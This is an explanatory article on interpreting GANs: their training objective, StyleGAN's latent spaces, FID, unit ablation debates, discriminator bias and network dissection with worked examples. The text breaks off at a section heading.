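# Interpreting generative adversarial networks: what hidden units and latent directions mean

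## How a GAN makes an image, and where its hidden variables are

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a machine-learning system trained on a collection of images to produce new images of the same kind. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at the Université de Montréal devised it in 2014. It consists of two neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training gradually adjusts the constants in this arithmetic, called weights. One network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers into an image. The other, the discriminator, takes an image and estimates the probability, as a number between 0 and 1, that it came from the real collection rather than the generator.

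A well-trained generator can produce convincing faces, bedrooms or churches, but nobody specifies during training what its internal numbers should represent. Researchers who interpret GANs try to find out afterwards whether these numbers represent anything. Much of this work concerns hidden variables midway through the generator and the kinds of object, such as trees or windows, associated with them. Another large part concerns the random numbers at the input, and whether moving them in some direction can, for example, make a face older without changing the rest of the picture.

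### The adversarial game

The two networks have opposed goals. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, likens the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police. At each training step the procedure draws a batch of real images and a batch of random lists, which researchers call latent codes. It then nudges both sets of weights. The change to the discriminator moves its output towards 1 on real images and towards 0 on generated ones, and the change to the generator raises the discriminator's output on generated images. In symbols:

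$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here x is a real image, z is a latent code, G(z) is the image the generator makes from z, D is the discriminator's output, and E is an average over many draws. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase V and the generator to decrease it.

If both networks could represent any function, the game would be at equilibrium when generated images had the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator output one half everywhere. Actual networks have no such guarantee. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that V is nonconvex in the generator's weights and nonconcave in the discriminator's, so the classical convergence theorems do not apply. In practice, training can diverge, or the generator can produce only a few kinds of image, a failure called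 mode collapse.

Practitioners also tend to change the generator's half of the formula, so that the generator maximises log D(G(z)) instead of minimising log(1 − D(G(z))). Early in training, the discriminator rejects generated images with near certainty. The curve of log(1 − D) is almost flat there, so the generator's weights receive hardly any signal about which way to move. The change avoids this problem, though Goodfellow acknowledges that it is a heuristic with no deeper theory behind it.

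Neither version of the objective includes a term for what the internal variables mean. The generator's loss depends on each image only through the single number D(G(z)), and even the training photographs affect the generator only through the discriminator. Suppose that the first coordinate of a generator's latent code controlled smiling and nothing else. Now apply a fixed rotation R to each code first, so that the generator computes G(Rz) instead of G(z). If the codes come from a standard Gaussian (each number drawn independently from the same bell curve), rotating them doesn't change their distribution. The new generator therefore produces the same images with the same frequencies, and V is identical for every possible discriminator, but smiling now depends on a mixture of many coordinates. Both generators score the same on the objective, so if trained GANs do have variables that each control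 one feature, the explanation has to lie in the architecture or in the particular course of training.

### From a latent code to pixels

DCGAN, an early design that made convolutional GANs reasonably stable to train, is small enough to follow from end to end. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) gave it a latent code of 100 numbers drawn from a uniform distribution. Later designs such as StyleGAN use a Gaussian instead, but the steps below are the same for both.

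The first layer multiplies the code by a matrix and arranges the result as a stack of 4-by-4 grids. Four convolutional layers follow. Each one slides a small window of weights across the stack and, at every position, computes weighted sums of the values under the window. In DCGAN, each of these layers also doubles the height and width, from 4 to 8, 16, 32 and then 64. Between layers, a function sets negative values to zero. The last layer outputs three grids, which hold the red, green and blue intensities of a 64-by-64-pixel picture.

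The grids in between are the feature maps, and they are where many of the hidden variables sit. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, describe them by cutting the generator in two at a chosen layer:

$$r = h(z), \qquad x = f(r) = f(h(z)) = G(z)$$

The function h is everything up to the cut, and f is everything after it. The intermediate result r is a block of numbers with a height, a width and a number of channels. A unit is one of those channels, including its whole feature map. A layer with 512 channels on an 8-by-8 grid has 512 units and 32,768 activation values. Since f computes the entire picture from r alone, r must contain the information about whether the picture shows a tree. Bau and colleagues therefore assume the information is present and study how it is represented, specifically whether a limited set of units represents the tree while the other units hardly affect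 it.

Unlike a coordinate of the latent code z, a unit's activation is tied to a location in the image. A high value in the top left of a feature map mainly affects the top left of the image. After training, the weights are the same for every image, while latent codes and activations change from one image to the next.

The generators in *GAN Dissection* were variants of Progressive GAN. In *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017) trained it by starting the generator and discriminator at a resolution of 4 by 4 pixels and adding layers until the output reached 1024 by 1024. They treat the discriminator as an adaptive loss function and discard it after training, which partly explains why researchers looking for meaning in GANs have concentrated on the generator.

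### StyleGAN's longer route

In DCGAN and Progressive GAN, the latent code enters only at the first layer. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) changed this with StyleGAN, the model in which researchers have since looked for most of the meaningful directions. In StyleGAN, a mapping network of eight fully connected layers turns the code z, a vector of 512 numbers, into a second vector w of the same length. The synthesis network, which draws the picture, starts from a learned 4 by 4 by 512 block of constants instead of z. This block is the same for every image, and w acts on the network at every layer.

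It does so through styles. Each layer has its own learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) that converts w into style parameters for that layer. In the original StyleGAN there are two per feature map. The layer first normalises the feature map $x_i$ by its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, then scales and shifts it:

$$\text{AdaIN}(x_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

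The same pair of numbers applies across the whole image, so a style parameter can make a feature stronger or weaker but cannot move it. Random noise, added separately at each pixel, supplies incidental detail such as the exact placement of hairs.

StyleGAN2 is a revision of the same design. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, traced blob-like artefacts in StyleGAN's pictures to the normalisation step and replaced it. In the new version a single style parameter $s_i$ per channel multiplies the convolution weights that read from that channel. If ω stands for a weight, i for the input channel, j for the output channel and k for the position in the window, then

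$$\omega'_{ijk} = s_i\,\omega_{ijk}, \qquad \omega''_{ijk} = \omega'_{ijk} \Big/ \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i,k} \omega'^{\,2}_{ijk} + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The second step keeps the output at a steady overall strength. StyleGAN2 also adds a term to the training objective, path length regularisation, under which a step of fixed size in w should change the image by a fixed amount. The term favours smoothness, and it does not favour nameable variables: rotating the space of w leaves its value unchanged, just as rotating z leaves V unchanged.

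A style-based generator therefore has several latent spaces. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, give their sizes for the StyleGAN2 that produces 1024-pixel images:

| Space | One point in it | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Z | the random code z | 512 |
| W | the mapping network's output w, shared by all layers | 512 |
| W+ | a separate w for each of the 18 layers | 9216 |
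| S | the style parameters of all layers together | 9088 |

S has 9088 coordinates, called style channels. 6048 of them scale the channels of the feature maps, and the other 3040 belong to small blocks that convert feature maps into colours at each resolution. Wu and colleagues found that S is the most disentangled of these spaces, meaning that its coordinates come closest to controlling one attribute each.

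Ordinary images occupy only a small part of the large spaces W+ and S. Each image uses one w for all 18 layers, so ordinary images lie in a 512-dimensional slice of W+ and, since the maps from w to the styles are affine, in a slice of S with at most 512 dimensions. Editing a single style channel usually moves an image off that slice. The result can still look fine, but the generator's usual sampling doesn't guarantee it. When Wu and colleagues assembled points of W+ from 18 unrelated codes, the images were somewhat less natural.

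W+ is used mainly for finding codes that reproduce real photographs and for style mixing, in which some layers take their w from one image and the rest from another. In the original StyleGAN experiments with faces, copying the styles at resolutions of 4 to 8 pixels from a second face brought over its pose, face shape and eyeglasses. Copying those at 16 to 32 pixels brought over smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and copying those from 64 pixels upwards brought over mainly the colour scheme and fine texture.

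BigGAN, a large GAN, uses a method similar to style-based control. It generates images of a requested category from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and feeds that category into the normalisation steps inside the network.

### Truncation and FID

Codes far from the average tend to give worse pictures, because the training data offer few examples of what lies there. Truncation pulls codes back towards the middle. In W, with $\bar{w}$ the average of w over many random codes,

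$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad \psi < 1$$

At ψ = 0 every code gives the same average image, and values between 0 and 1 improve quality but reduce variety. The sample faces in the StyleGAN paper use ψ = 0.7 in the coarser layers. Published samples can therefore look better, and more alike, than a generator's full range of output.

The usual yardstick for image quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. One passes real and generated images through Inception-V3, a network trained to classify photographs, and records the features that it computes for each image. With μ and Σ the mean and covariance of the features, and subscripts r and g for real and generated,

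$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID is better. Researchers commonly compute it from 50,000 generated images, as *Few-Step Generation via Data-Space Iteration* (2026) does. On FFHQ, a set of 70,000 photographs of faces, StyleGAN had an FID of 4.40 and StyleGAN2 lowered it to 2.84.

FID does not always track image quality. The StyleGAN2 paper shows generators with identical FID but plainly different quality, and suggests that Inception's features may respond more to texture than to shape. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) likewise found clear distortions in images from models with low FID. FID is also computed only from the images, so the rotated generator in the thought experiment above would have the same FID as the original.

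### GANs in 2025 and 2026

Diffusion models have replaced GANs in most image generation. A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove random noise from images. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise over many passes, whereas a GAN generates an image in one pass.

Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026), in *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs*, compare GANs and diffusion models on ImageNet at 256 pixels. BigGAN has an FID of 6.95. The best multi-step diffusion system in their table does better, at 1.13, but runs its network about 500 times per image. Their own GAN, CAT, reaches 1.56 in a single pass. Speed was long the GAN's advantage, but other kinds of model can now generate an image in one pass too. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports an FID of 1.29 with one such method. GANs are still used in some specialised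 work. For instance, *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses one to synthesise embryo images where data are scarce.

The CAT paper also gives a reason for caution when interpreting a generator layer by layer. Hyun and colleagues studied a transformer-based GAN (transformers are the architecture behind most language models) in which each stage outputs its own small image. They found that later stages redrew the picture, although such stages are commonly assumed to refine an early sketch. The distance between the intermediate images and the final one was often more than 0.8 times the magnitude of the final image, and it did not shrink from stage to stage. An extra training term that ties each stage to the final output reduced the effect, so it seems to come from how the GAN was trained and may not hold for every GAN.

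R3GAN, the modernised GAN in the embryo work, comes from *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025). They attribute the decline of GANs partly to a reputation for unstable training and partly to network designs that had barely changed since 2015. Their discriminator scores each generated image relative to a real one, and two penalties keep its output from changing too steeply around real and generated images. On a test set with 1000 distinct kinds of image, a GAN trained with the new loss generated all 1000, compared with 693 for the classic loss with the same penalties. Removing StyleGAN2's special features, including the mapping network and styles, worsened FID on 256-pixel faces from 7.52 to 12.46 in short training runs. The new loss and more modern layers brought it down to 7.05. With full training, R3GAN reached 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

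A GAN can make good images without styles. The spaces that have been most useful for interpretation, W, W+ and S, belong to one line of architectures, and R3GAN has none of them. To interpret R3GAN, a researcher would have to work with its latent code of 64 numbers, its feature maps and its weights.

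## Why explaining a generator differs from explaining a classifier

Most early methods for interpreting image networks were designed for classifiers. A classifier takes an image and scores each label on a fixed list, such as "ski resort" or "bedroom". In a generator, the image is the output rather than the input, which changes which methods work and what their results mean.

### Inputs without meaning

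Researchers often explain why a classifier labelled a photograph "lion" by drawing a heatmap of the regions that contributed most to the label. A bright patch over the mane is informative because the viewer can see the mane. A generator's input, however, is a list of perhaps 512 random numbers. Researchers can compute how much each number contributed to a lamp in the finished picture, but a large contribution from the 37th number explains nothing, because nobody knows what that number stands for. The contributions also depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. The same lamps depend on different coordinates in the rotated generator G(Rz) from the earlier thought experiment.

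A heatmap of a hidden unit is still useful when laid over the output. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found that unit 381 in a kitchen generator is active wherever lamp shades appear. They point out that the unit cannot be detecting lamp shades, because it activates before the picture exists. It is part of the computation that draws them. In a classifier, a tree in the photograph causes a tree unit to activate, and the researcher asks whether the network goes on to use that activity. In a generator, the researcher asks whether the activity produces the tree or merely accompanies it.

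### What a hidden layer has to contain

A classifier can discard information. It doesn't need the colour of anyone's jacket to recognise a ski resort, so that colour may be gone by the last layers. To test whether a given layer still carries it, researchers often train a probe, a small second classifier, to predict the colour from the layer's activations.

When a generator draws a tree, the activations r of an intermediate layer must contain the information needed to draw it, because the later layers produce the image from r alone. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues therefore ask how r encodes an object, and look for a limited set of units on which the object mainly depends. Such a set may not exist. Information about the tree could be spread over all 512 units of a layer, and a probe might still read it easily, but the probe's success would then reveal very little about how the generator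 draws trees.

This argument holds exactly for Progressive GAN, the design they studied, because its latent code enters only at the first layer. In StyleGAN, w and fresh noise also reach every later layer, so the feature maps at a middle layer do not determine the image alone. The argument applies to StyleGAN only if r also includes the styles and noise that enter after that layer.

### Labels and measurements from a judge network

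People have labelled the photographs in a classifier's test set, but a generator can produce an unlimited number of new images, all without labels. Researchers therefore use a judge, a separate network trained on labelled photographs, to identify what each generated image shows. In the 2020 study the judge was a segmentation network, which assigns object classes to the pixels of an image. It can recognise 335 object classes and 1,452 object parts. For properties of the whole image, such as its lighting, the judge can be an ordinary classifier. Zhou (2021), in *Interpreting Generative Adversarial Networks for Interactive Image Generation*, lists a larger vocabulary of labels among the open problems, since a method that relies on a judge can only find what the judge has a label for.

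Segmentation models also make mistakes. Bau and colleagues report the area where the model's segmentation and the human annotation overlap, as a share of the total area the two cover. The averages are 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. These averages cover many classes, and scores are probably higher for common ones such as trees. But the model was trained on real photographs, so distortions in generated images may cause further errors.

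The same judge named the units in both kinds of network, but its errors matter more for the generator. After switching off some of a classifier's units, researchers can count how many photographs still receive the label that people gave them. A generator's images have no correct answer, so researchers must also use the judge to measure the effect, for example by comparing the area of trees before and after. The average causal effect, which Bau and colleagues had already used in *GAN Dissection*, is based on such comparisons. The generator's images do, however, let researchers see whether the church behind the trees stayed intact or the sky changed colour, whereas an accuracy score measures only how many answers were right.

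### One method applied to both networks

The classifier in the 2020 study was VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. It classified 53.3% of held-out photographs correctly, compared with 0.27% for guessing. The generator was a Progressive GAN trained on kitchens. Neither was trained with object labels, yet both developed units whose feature maps match objects. Unit 150 in the classifier's last convolutional layer matches airplanes, although the training labels include only scenes such as "airfield" and "hangar". Bau and colleagues used that unit alone to pick out airplanes among ImageNet photographs, with a balanced accuracy of 85.6% (guessing gives 50%).

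Object units appear at different depths in the two networks. In VGG-16, they cover the most object classes in the last convolutional layer, conv5_3, with 51 classes compared with 28 two layers earlier. In the kitchen generator, they peak in the middle layers, at layer5 of 15, where 19 units match whole objects and 41 match parts of objects. This pattern fits the fact that a classifier's last layers are close to the label, while a generator's are close to the pixels. The size of an object relative to a grid cell may also matter, since the feature maps at the two peaks have similar grids, 14 by 14 and 16 by 16. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the VGG-16 layer with only 28 object classes also has a 14-by-14 grid.

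Bau and colleagues tested whether the classifier relies on its object units by forcing chosen units to output zero, without retraining the network, and measuring how accurately it could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. They ranked the 512 units of conv5_3 by how much removing each one reduced this accuracy on training photographs, then ran the test on held-out photographs. For ski resorts, the four most important units match snow, mountains, houses and trees.

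| Units kept in conv5_3 | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing just the top four units lowered accuracy on ski resorts to 64.0%. The other scenes showed the same pattern, each with its own 20 units. Removing a scene's top 20 units lowered its accuracy to an average of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by an average of only 3.6 percentage points.

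Removing these units was expected to do some damage, because the ranking selected them for that effect. The more surprising result is that so few units are nearly enough to recognise one scene, and that recognition of other scenes hardly gets worse without them. The ranking did not consider whether a unit matches an object. A separate comparison provides evidence that a unit's importance is related to how well it matches one: units that ranked in the top four for many scenes also matched objects and other visual concepts most closely. A unit that matches snow or trees is useful for recognising several kinds of place.

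The same units helped explain adversarial attacks, which are changes to a photograph too small for people to notice that make a classifier give the wrong label. When an attack made the classifier label a ski resort as a bedroom, activity fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees and rose in those for beds, people's heads and sofas. Across 1,000 attacked photographs, the units whose activity changed most were those most important to the true and false labels.

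### Do selective units matter?

Two years before this study, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had questioned whether units that respond to one kind of thing deserve so much attention. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most and μ_−max is its average over all other classes. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1, and a unit that is equally active for all classes scores 0.

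Morcos and colleagues then ablated units, setting them to zero, in three classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. If selective units matter more, ablating them should do more harm. The rank correlation between selectivity and harm was only 0.095 for the digits and −0.428 for CIFAR-10, where more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, made units less selective and networks more robust to ablation. Morcos and colleagues concluded that explanations based on highly selective units may be misleading, but cautioned that they had measured selectivity only for classes and that features might be different. For example, an object unit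 that matches trees perfectly could have low class selectivity, because trees appear in many scenes.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. They removed a unit that responds to beds from AlexNet, an older classifier they had trained on the same 365 scenes. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. With 365 classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by only about 0.06 points, so both sets of results can be true. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selective units matter less for overall accuracy, but found that they matter more for the class whose accuracy falls most.

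The largest of 365 accuracy losses will be partly luck, so it is important to compare it with the results of other ablations. Removing random mixtures of units harmed individual classes less than removing actual units. When Zhou and colleagues removed the ten units that mattered most for a class, accuracy on that class fell by more than 40 points on average, while removing ten random units changed almost nothing. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found that some units matter for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

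How much the units specialise depends on how the network is trained. Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet with dropout on its last convolutional layer, which turns off a random half of the units at each training step. The network's accuracy fell by 2%, removing any single unit did much less harm, and far fewer units matched a nameable concept.

Ablation cannot settle whether a network needed selective units. Training adjusts the rest of the network to each unit's presence, so removing a unit afterwards is not the same as training without it. Other units may also carry the same information and hide the loss. Leavitt and Morcos raise both points in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), and instead control how selective the units become by adding a term to the training objective. In their follow-up work, reducing selectivity made networks more robust to ordinary image corruption, according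 to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020). Increasing it made them more robust to adversarial attacks, as *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) recounts. The 2023 paper itself finds that selectivity is important in the early epochs, the first passes through the training data.

A generator has no classification accuracy, so the test that Morcos and colleagues used does not apply to it directly. Duplicated information is still a problem, because if several units can each draw a tree, switching one off may change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the unit has no part in drawing trees. Bau and colleagues found in *GAN Dissection* that an object usually depends on more than one unit, so they intervened on sets of units.

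### The discriminator

The discriminator is a classifier too, so heatmaps and accuracy tests work on it as they do on any other. Researchers have nevertheless concentrated on the generator, mainly because it is the network that people go on using after training. The discriminator's score is also harder to interpret than an ordinary label. For a fixed generator, the discriminator that maximises the training objective V is

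$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{data}(x)}{p_{data}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where p_data(x) describes how common the image x is among real images and p_g(x) how common it is among generated ones. Even a perfect discriminator would therefore not measure how much something looks like a face. A face would score highly if the generator produced that sort of face too rarely, and the same face could score lower after more training of the generator.

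*Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (Grissom, Lei and colleagues, 2024) studied the discriminator of StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2, by running it on every photograph in its training set, FFHQ. Scores rose steadily with luminance (brightness) and were higher for lighter skin and for redder images. Human raters labelled none of the 100 highest-scoring faces as Black, but Black was their most common racial label for the 100 lowest-scoring faces. Very bright photographs are uncommon in FFHQ, and so is pink hair, which appeared in many of the top-scoring images. The scores therefore do not simply reflect how often a feature occurs in the training data.

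In a second test, Grissom and colleagues used photographs from Google Image Search that raters had labeled for race and hair length. The discriminator scored men with long hair lower than men with short hair, and it scored Black men with long hair lowest of all. The researchers argue that a biased discriminator will make its generator biased.

Under the formula for D*, the pink hair result could also occur if the generator produces pink hair even more rarely than it appears in FFHQ. Both tests used real photographs, so they cannot rule this out. The same explanation fits the skin tone results poorly. If the generator made too few dark-skinned faces, an ideal discriminator would score such faces higher, but this one scored them lower. This suggests that the discriminator departs from the ideal, though the evidence comes from a single trained discriminator.

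### Using a GAN to explain something else

Some research resembles GAN interpretation but aims to understand another system. It also moves latent codes and names what changes in the picture, but it uses the GAN as a tool for producing images.

Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, wanted to know what makes an image memorable. They took MemNet, a network that predicts how well people will remember a picture, and searched BigGAN's latent space for a direction θ that raises its prediction. If A is MemNet's score, y is the image category and α is the desired change, training adjusts θ to minimise the average of

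$$\big[A(G(z + \alpha\theta,\, y)) - (A(G(z, y)) + \alpha)\big]^2$$

The category stays fixed, so an image of a cheeseburger must become more memorable while still showing a cheeseburger. As α increased, objects became larger, rounder and more central, and the images became brighter and less cluttered. These changes show what MemNet responds to. To test whether they also affect human memory, Goetschalckx and colleagues showed participants a stream of images and asked them to press a key at each repeat. Based on the fitted effect, the odds of recognising a repeated image roughly doubled between the lowest and highest settings of α. A second direction, trained only to enlarge the object, had a much weaker effect on memory, so size alone does not explain the result.

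GANalyze changes every relevant property at once. Google's StylEx, introduced in *Explaining in Style* (2021), separates them to explain an image classifier. It trains a StyleGAN2 together with an encoder, which turns a real photograph into a latent code. The generator also receives the classifier's output for the photograph, and an extra training term penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs for the photograph and its reconstruction. A search then finds the style channels that most change the classifier's output. For a classifier that estimates age from faces, one such channel controls glasses.

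With StylEx, changing at most ten channels reversed the classifier's decision for 93.9% of images in the age task, but for only 25.0% in a task with cats and dogs, where the two classes differ in too many ways. The same search on a StyleGAN2 trained without the classifier reversed 93.0% of decisions on age, but it failed completely on a retinal disease classifier, where StylEx reversed every decision. That StyleGAN2 produced only healthy retinas, so it had no channel for signs of disease. The channels StylEx finds for the disease exist because the classifier took part in training, so they are not evidence of what a StyleGAN learns by itself.

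## Units that match objects

A hidden unit matches an object if its feature map is high where that object appears in the picture and low elsewhere. This is the simplest sense in which a unit can have a meaning. For example, unit 65 in layer 3 of a dining-room generator is active on dining tables. The tables differ in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, so the unit does not follow one fixed pattern of pixels. A match shows only that the unit is active where the object appears, not that the unit produces the object.

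*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to measure how well hidden units in classifiers match objects. *GAN Dissection* (Bau and colleagues) adapted the method to generators.

### Dissection step by step

The researchers generate images from random latent codes and save the feature maps that produced each one. A segmentation network then segments each image. In *GAN Dissection*, this network recognises 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. To find units that specialise in one part of an object, Bau and colleagues also split each object into top, bottom, left and right halves, so "top half of a sofa" is a separate class.

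Feature maps are coarser than pictures. In layer 4 of these generators a feature map has 8 by 8 values, while the picture has 256 by 256 pixels. Dissection therefore enlarges the feature map to the size of the picture and applies a threshold, which leaves a mask of the pixels where the unit counts as active. The score for unit u and class c is the intersection over union (IoU) of this mask and the judge's mask:

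$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \wedge s_c(x)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \vee s_c(x)\big|}$$

Here $r_u^{\uparrow}$ is the enlarged feature map, $t_{u,c}$ is the threshold, $s_c(x)$ is the judge's mask for class c in image x, and the vertical bars count pixels. The numerator counts pixels in both masks, and the denominator counts pixels in at least one. An IoU of 1 means the masks are identical, and 0 means they never overlap.

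The threshold matters a great deal, because a low one makes the unit active nearly everywhere and a high one almost nowhere. *GAN Dissection* chooses the threshold that maximises the information quality ratio:

$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I(r_u^{\uparrow} > t;\; s_c(x))}{H(r_u^{\uparrow} > t,\; s_c(x))}$$

Each pixel has two yes-or-no values: whether the unit's activation there exceeds the threshold, and whether a segmentation network detects the class there. Let $p_{ab}$ be the share of pixels with the values a and b, and let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be the shares for each value alone. The joint entropy $H = -\sum p_{ab}\log_2 p_{ab}$ measures how unpredictable the pair is. The mutual information $I = \sum p_{ab}\log_2 \frac{p_{ab}}{p_a p_b}$ measures how much one value reveals about the other. The ratio $I/H$ is 0 when the values are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. Bau and colleagues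 choose the threshold on a separate set of images, so that the IoU isn't inflated by tuning on the images used to compute it.

A picture of 16 pixels is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that the enlarged feature map and the judge's mask for trees are

$$r^{\uparrow} = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 7 & 2 & 0\\ 8 & 6 & 1 & 0\\ 5 & 3 & 1 & 0\\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad s_{tree} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 0\\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

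With a threshold of 5.5, the unit is active at four pixels (9, 7, 8 and 6), all of them tree. It misses one tree pixel, the 2 in the top row, and the other 11 pixels are in neither mask. The shares are 4/16, 1/16 and 11/16, which give H = 1.12 bits and I = 0.59 bits, so the ratio I/H is 0.52. Other thresholds give lower ratios.

| Threshold | Active pixels | Active pixels that are tree | I/H | IoU |
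|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 5.5 | 4 | 4 | 0.52 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.26 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 5 | 0.38 | 5/7 = 0.71 |

Dissection would use 5.5 and give this unit a score of 0.80 for trees. It would then repeat the procedure for every other class and label the unit with the class that has the highest IoU. The information quality ratio could not replace the IoU as the final score, because it doesn't distinguish a unit that is active on a class from one that is active outside it. A unit that is active everywhere except on trees would have a ratio of 1 and an IoU of 0.

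### What dissection finds in Progressive GANs

On a sample of 1,000 images, the dining-table unit has an IoU of 0.34. The best-known sofa unit, number 37 in layer 4 of a living-room generator, has an IoU of 0.29. These scores are far from 1, but IoU is a strict measure. Two masks of equal area with an IoU of 0.34 overlap over about half of each mask. The segmentation network's mistakes also lower the score of a unit that follows the object well.

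Many units in a layer can match the same kind of object. In one layer of a dining-room generator, 31 of the 512 units match tables or parts of tables, and in one layer of a living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units match sofas. Units match different objects depending on what the generator learned to draw. Kitchen generators have units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, and a conference-room generator has separate units for a person's head and body.

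*On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short companion to the main paper, reports how many units match an object class in several layers of a living-room generator with 14 internal convolutional layers. It counts a unit as matching a class if its IoU is above 0.05 and its pixel accuracy, the share of pixels on which the two masks agree, is above 0.75.

| Layer | Units | Matching objects | Matching parts | Matching materials | Share with a label |
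|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 512 | 86 | 149 | 10 | 48% |
| 7 | 256 | 59 | 48 | 9 | 45% |
| 10 | 128 | 19 | 8 | 11 | 30% |

Only two units in layer 1 match a labelled concept. Both match the top half of the ceiling, with IoUs of 0.10 and 0.07, but they may just be more active near the top of every picture. Units that match objects and parts are most common in layers 4 to 7. Bau and colleagues describe the units from layer 10 on as matching mainly materials, edges and colours.

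The counts support this last claim less clearly than the first two. Layer 10 has fewer object units than layer 4 partly because it has a quarter as many units. As a share of the layer, object units fall only from 17% to 15%, and they still outnumber material units. Variety declines more clearly, from 28 different object parts in layer 4 to five in layer 10. The object classes that remain in layer 10 include ceilings, windows, sky and curtains, which a unit might match by brightness or texture alone. The available labels don't include edges, so that part of the description must come from looking at the images.

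Bau and colleagues also compared layer 4 in three versions of a Progressive GAN that generates bedrooms. The first was the baseline. In the second, the discriminator also received minibatch statistics, which measure how much the images in a training batch differ and help it detect a generator that keeps producing the same room. The third added pixelwise normalisation, which keeps the overall strength of activations steady. The last column gives the sliced Wasserstein distance, an image-quality measure for which lower is better.

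| Generator | Object units | Part units | Material units | Types matched | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74 | 84 | 9 | 24 | 7.60 |
| With minibatch statistics | 55 | 128 | 6 | 34 | 6.48 |
| With pixelwise normalisation as well | 82 | 128 | 16 | 33 | 4.01 |

Minibatch statistics raised the number of distinct objects, parts and materials matched by more than 40%, and pixelwise normalisation raised the number of labelled units by 19%. Bau and colleagues conclude that interpretable units become more common as image quality improves. That holds for the totals, but the number of units matching whole objects fell from 74 to 55 when minibatch statistics were added, and the IoU of the best bed unit fell from 0.18 to 0.11 before rising to 0.29. The comparison uses only one trained generator of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training.

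A similar trend appears within a single training run of a bedroom generator. In layer 4, the number of units matching objects, the number of object classes and the average IoU all grew as training went on. This suggests that the generator builds up its object units gradually. But Progressive GAN starts with very small pictures, and a segmentation network trained on ordinary photographs may fail to recognise a bed in them, so some of the early growth could come from the pictures getting better.

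### How low the bar is

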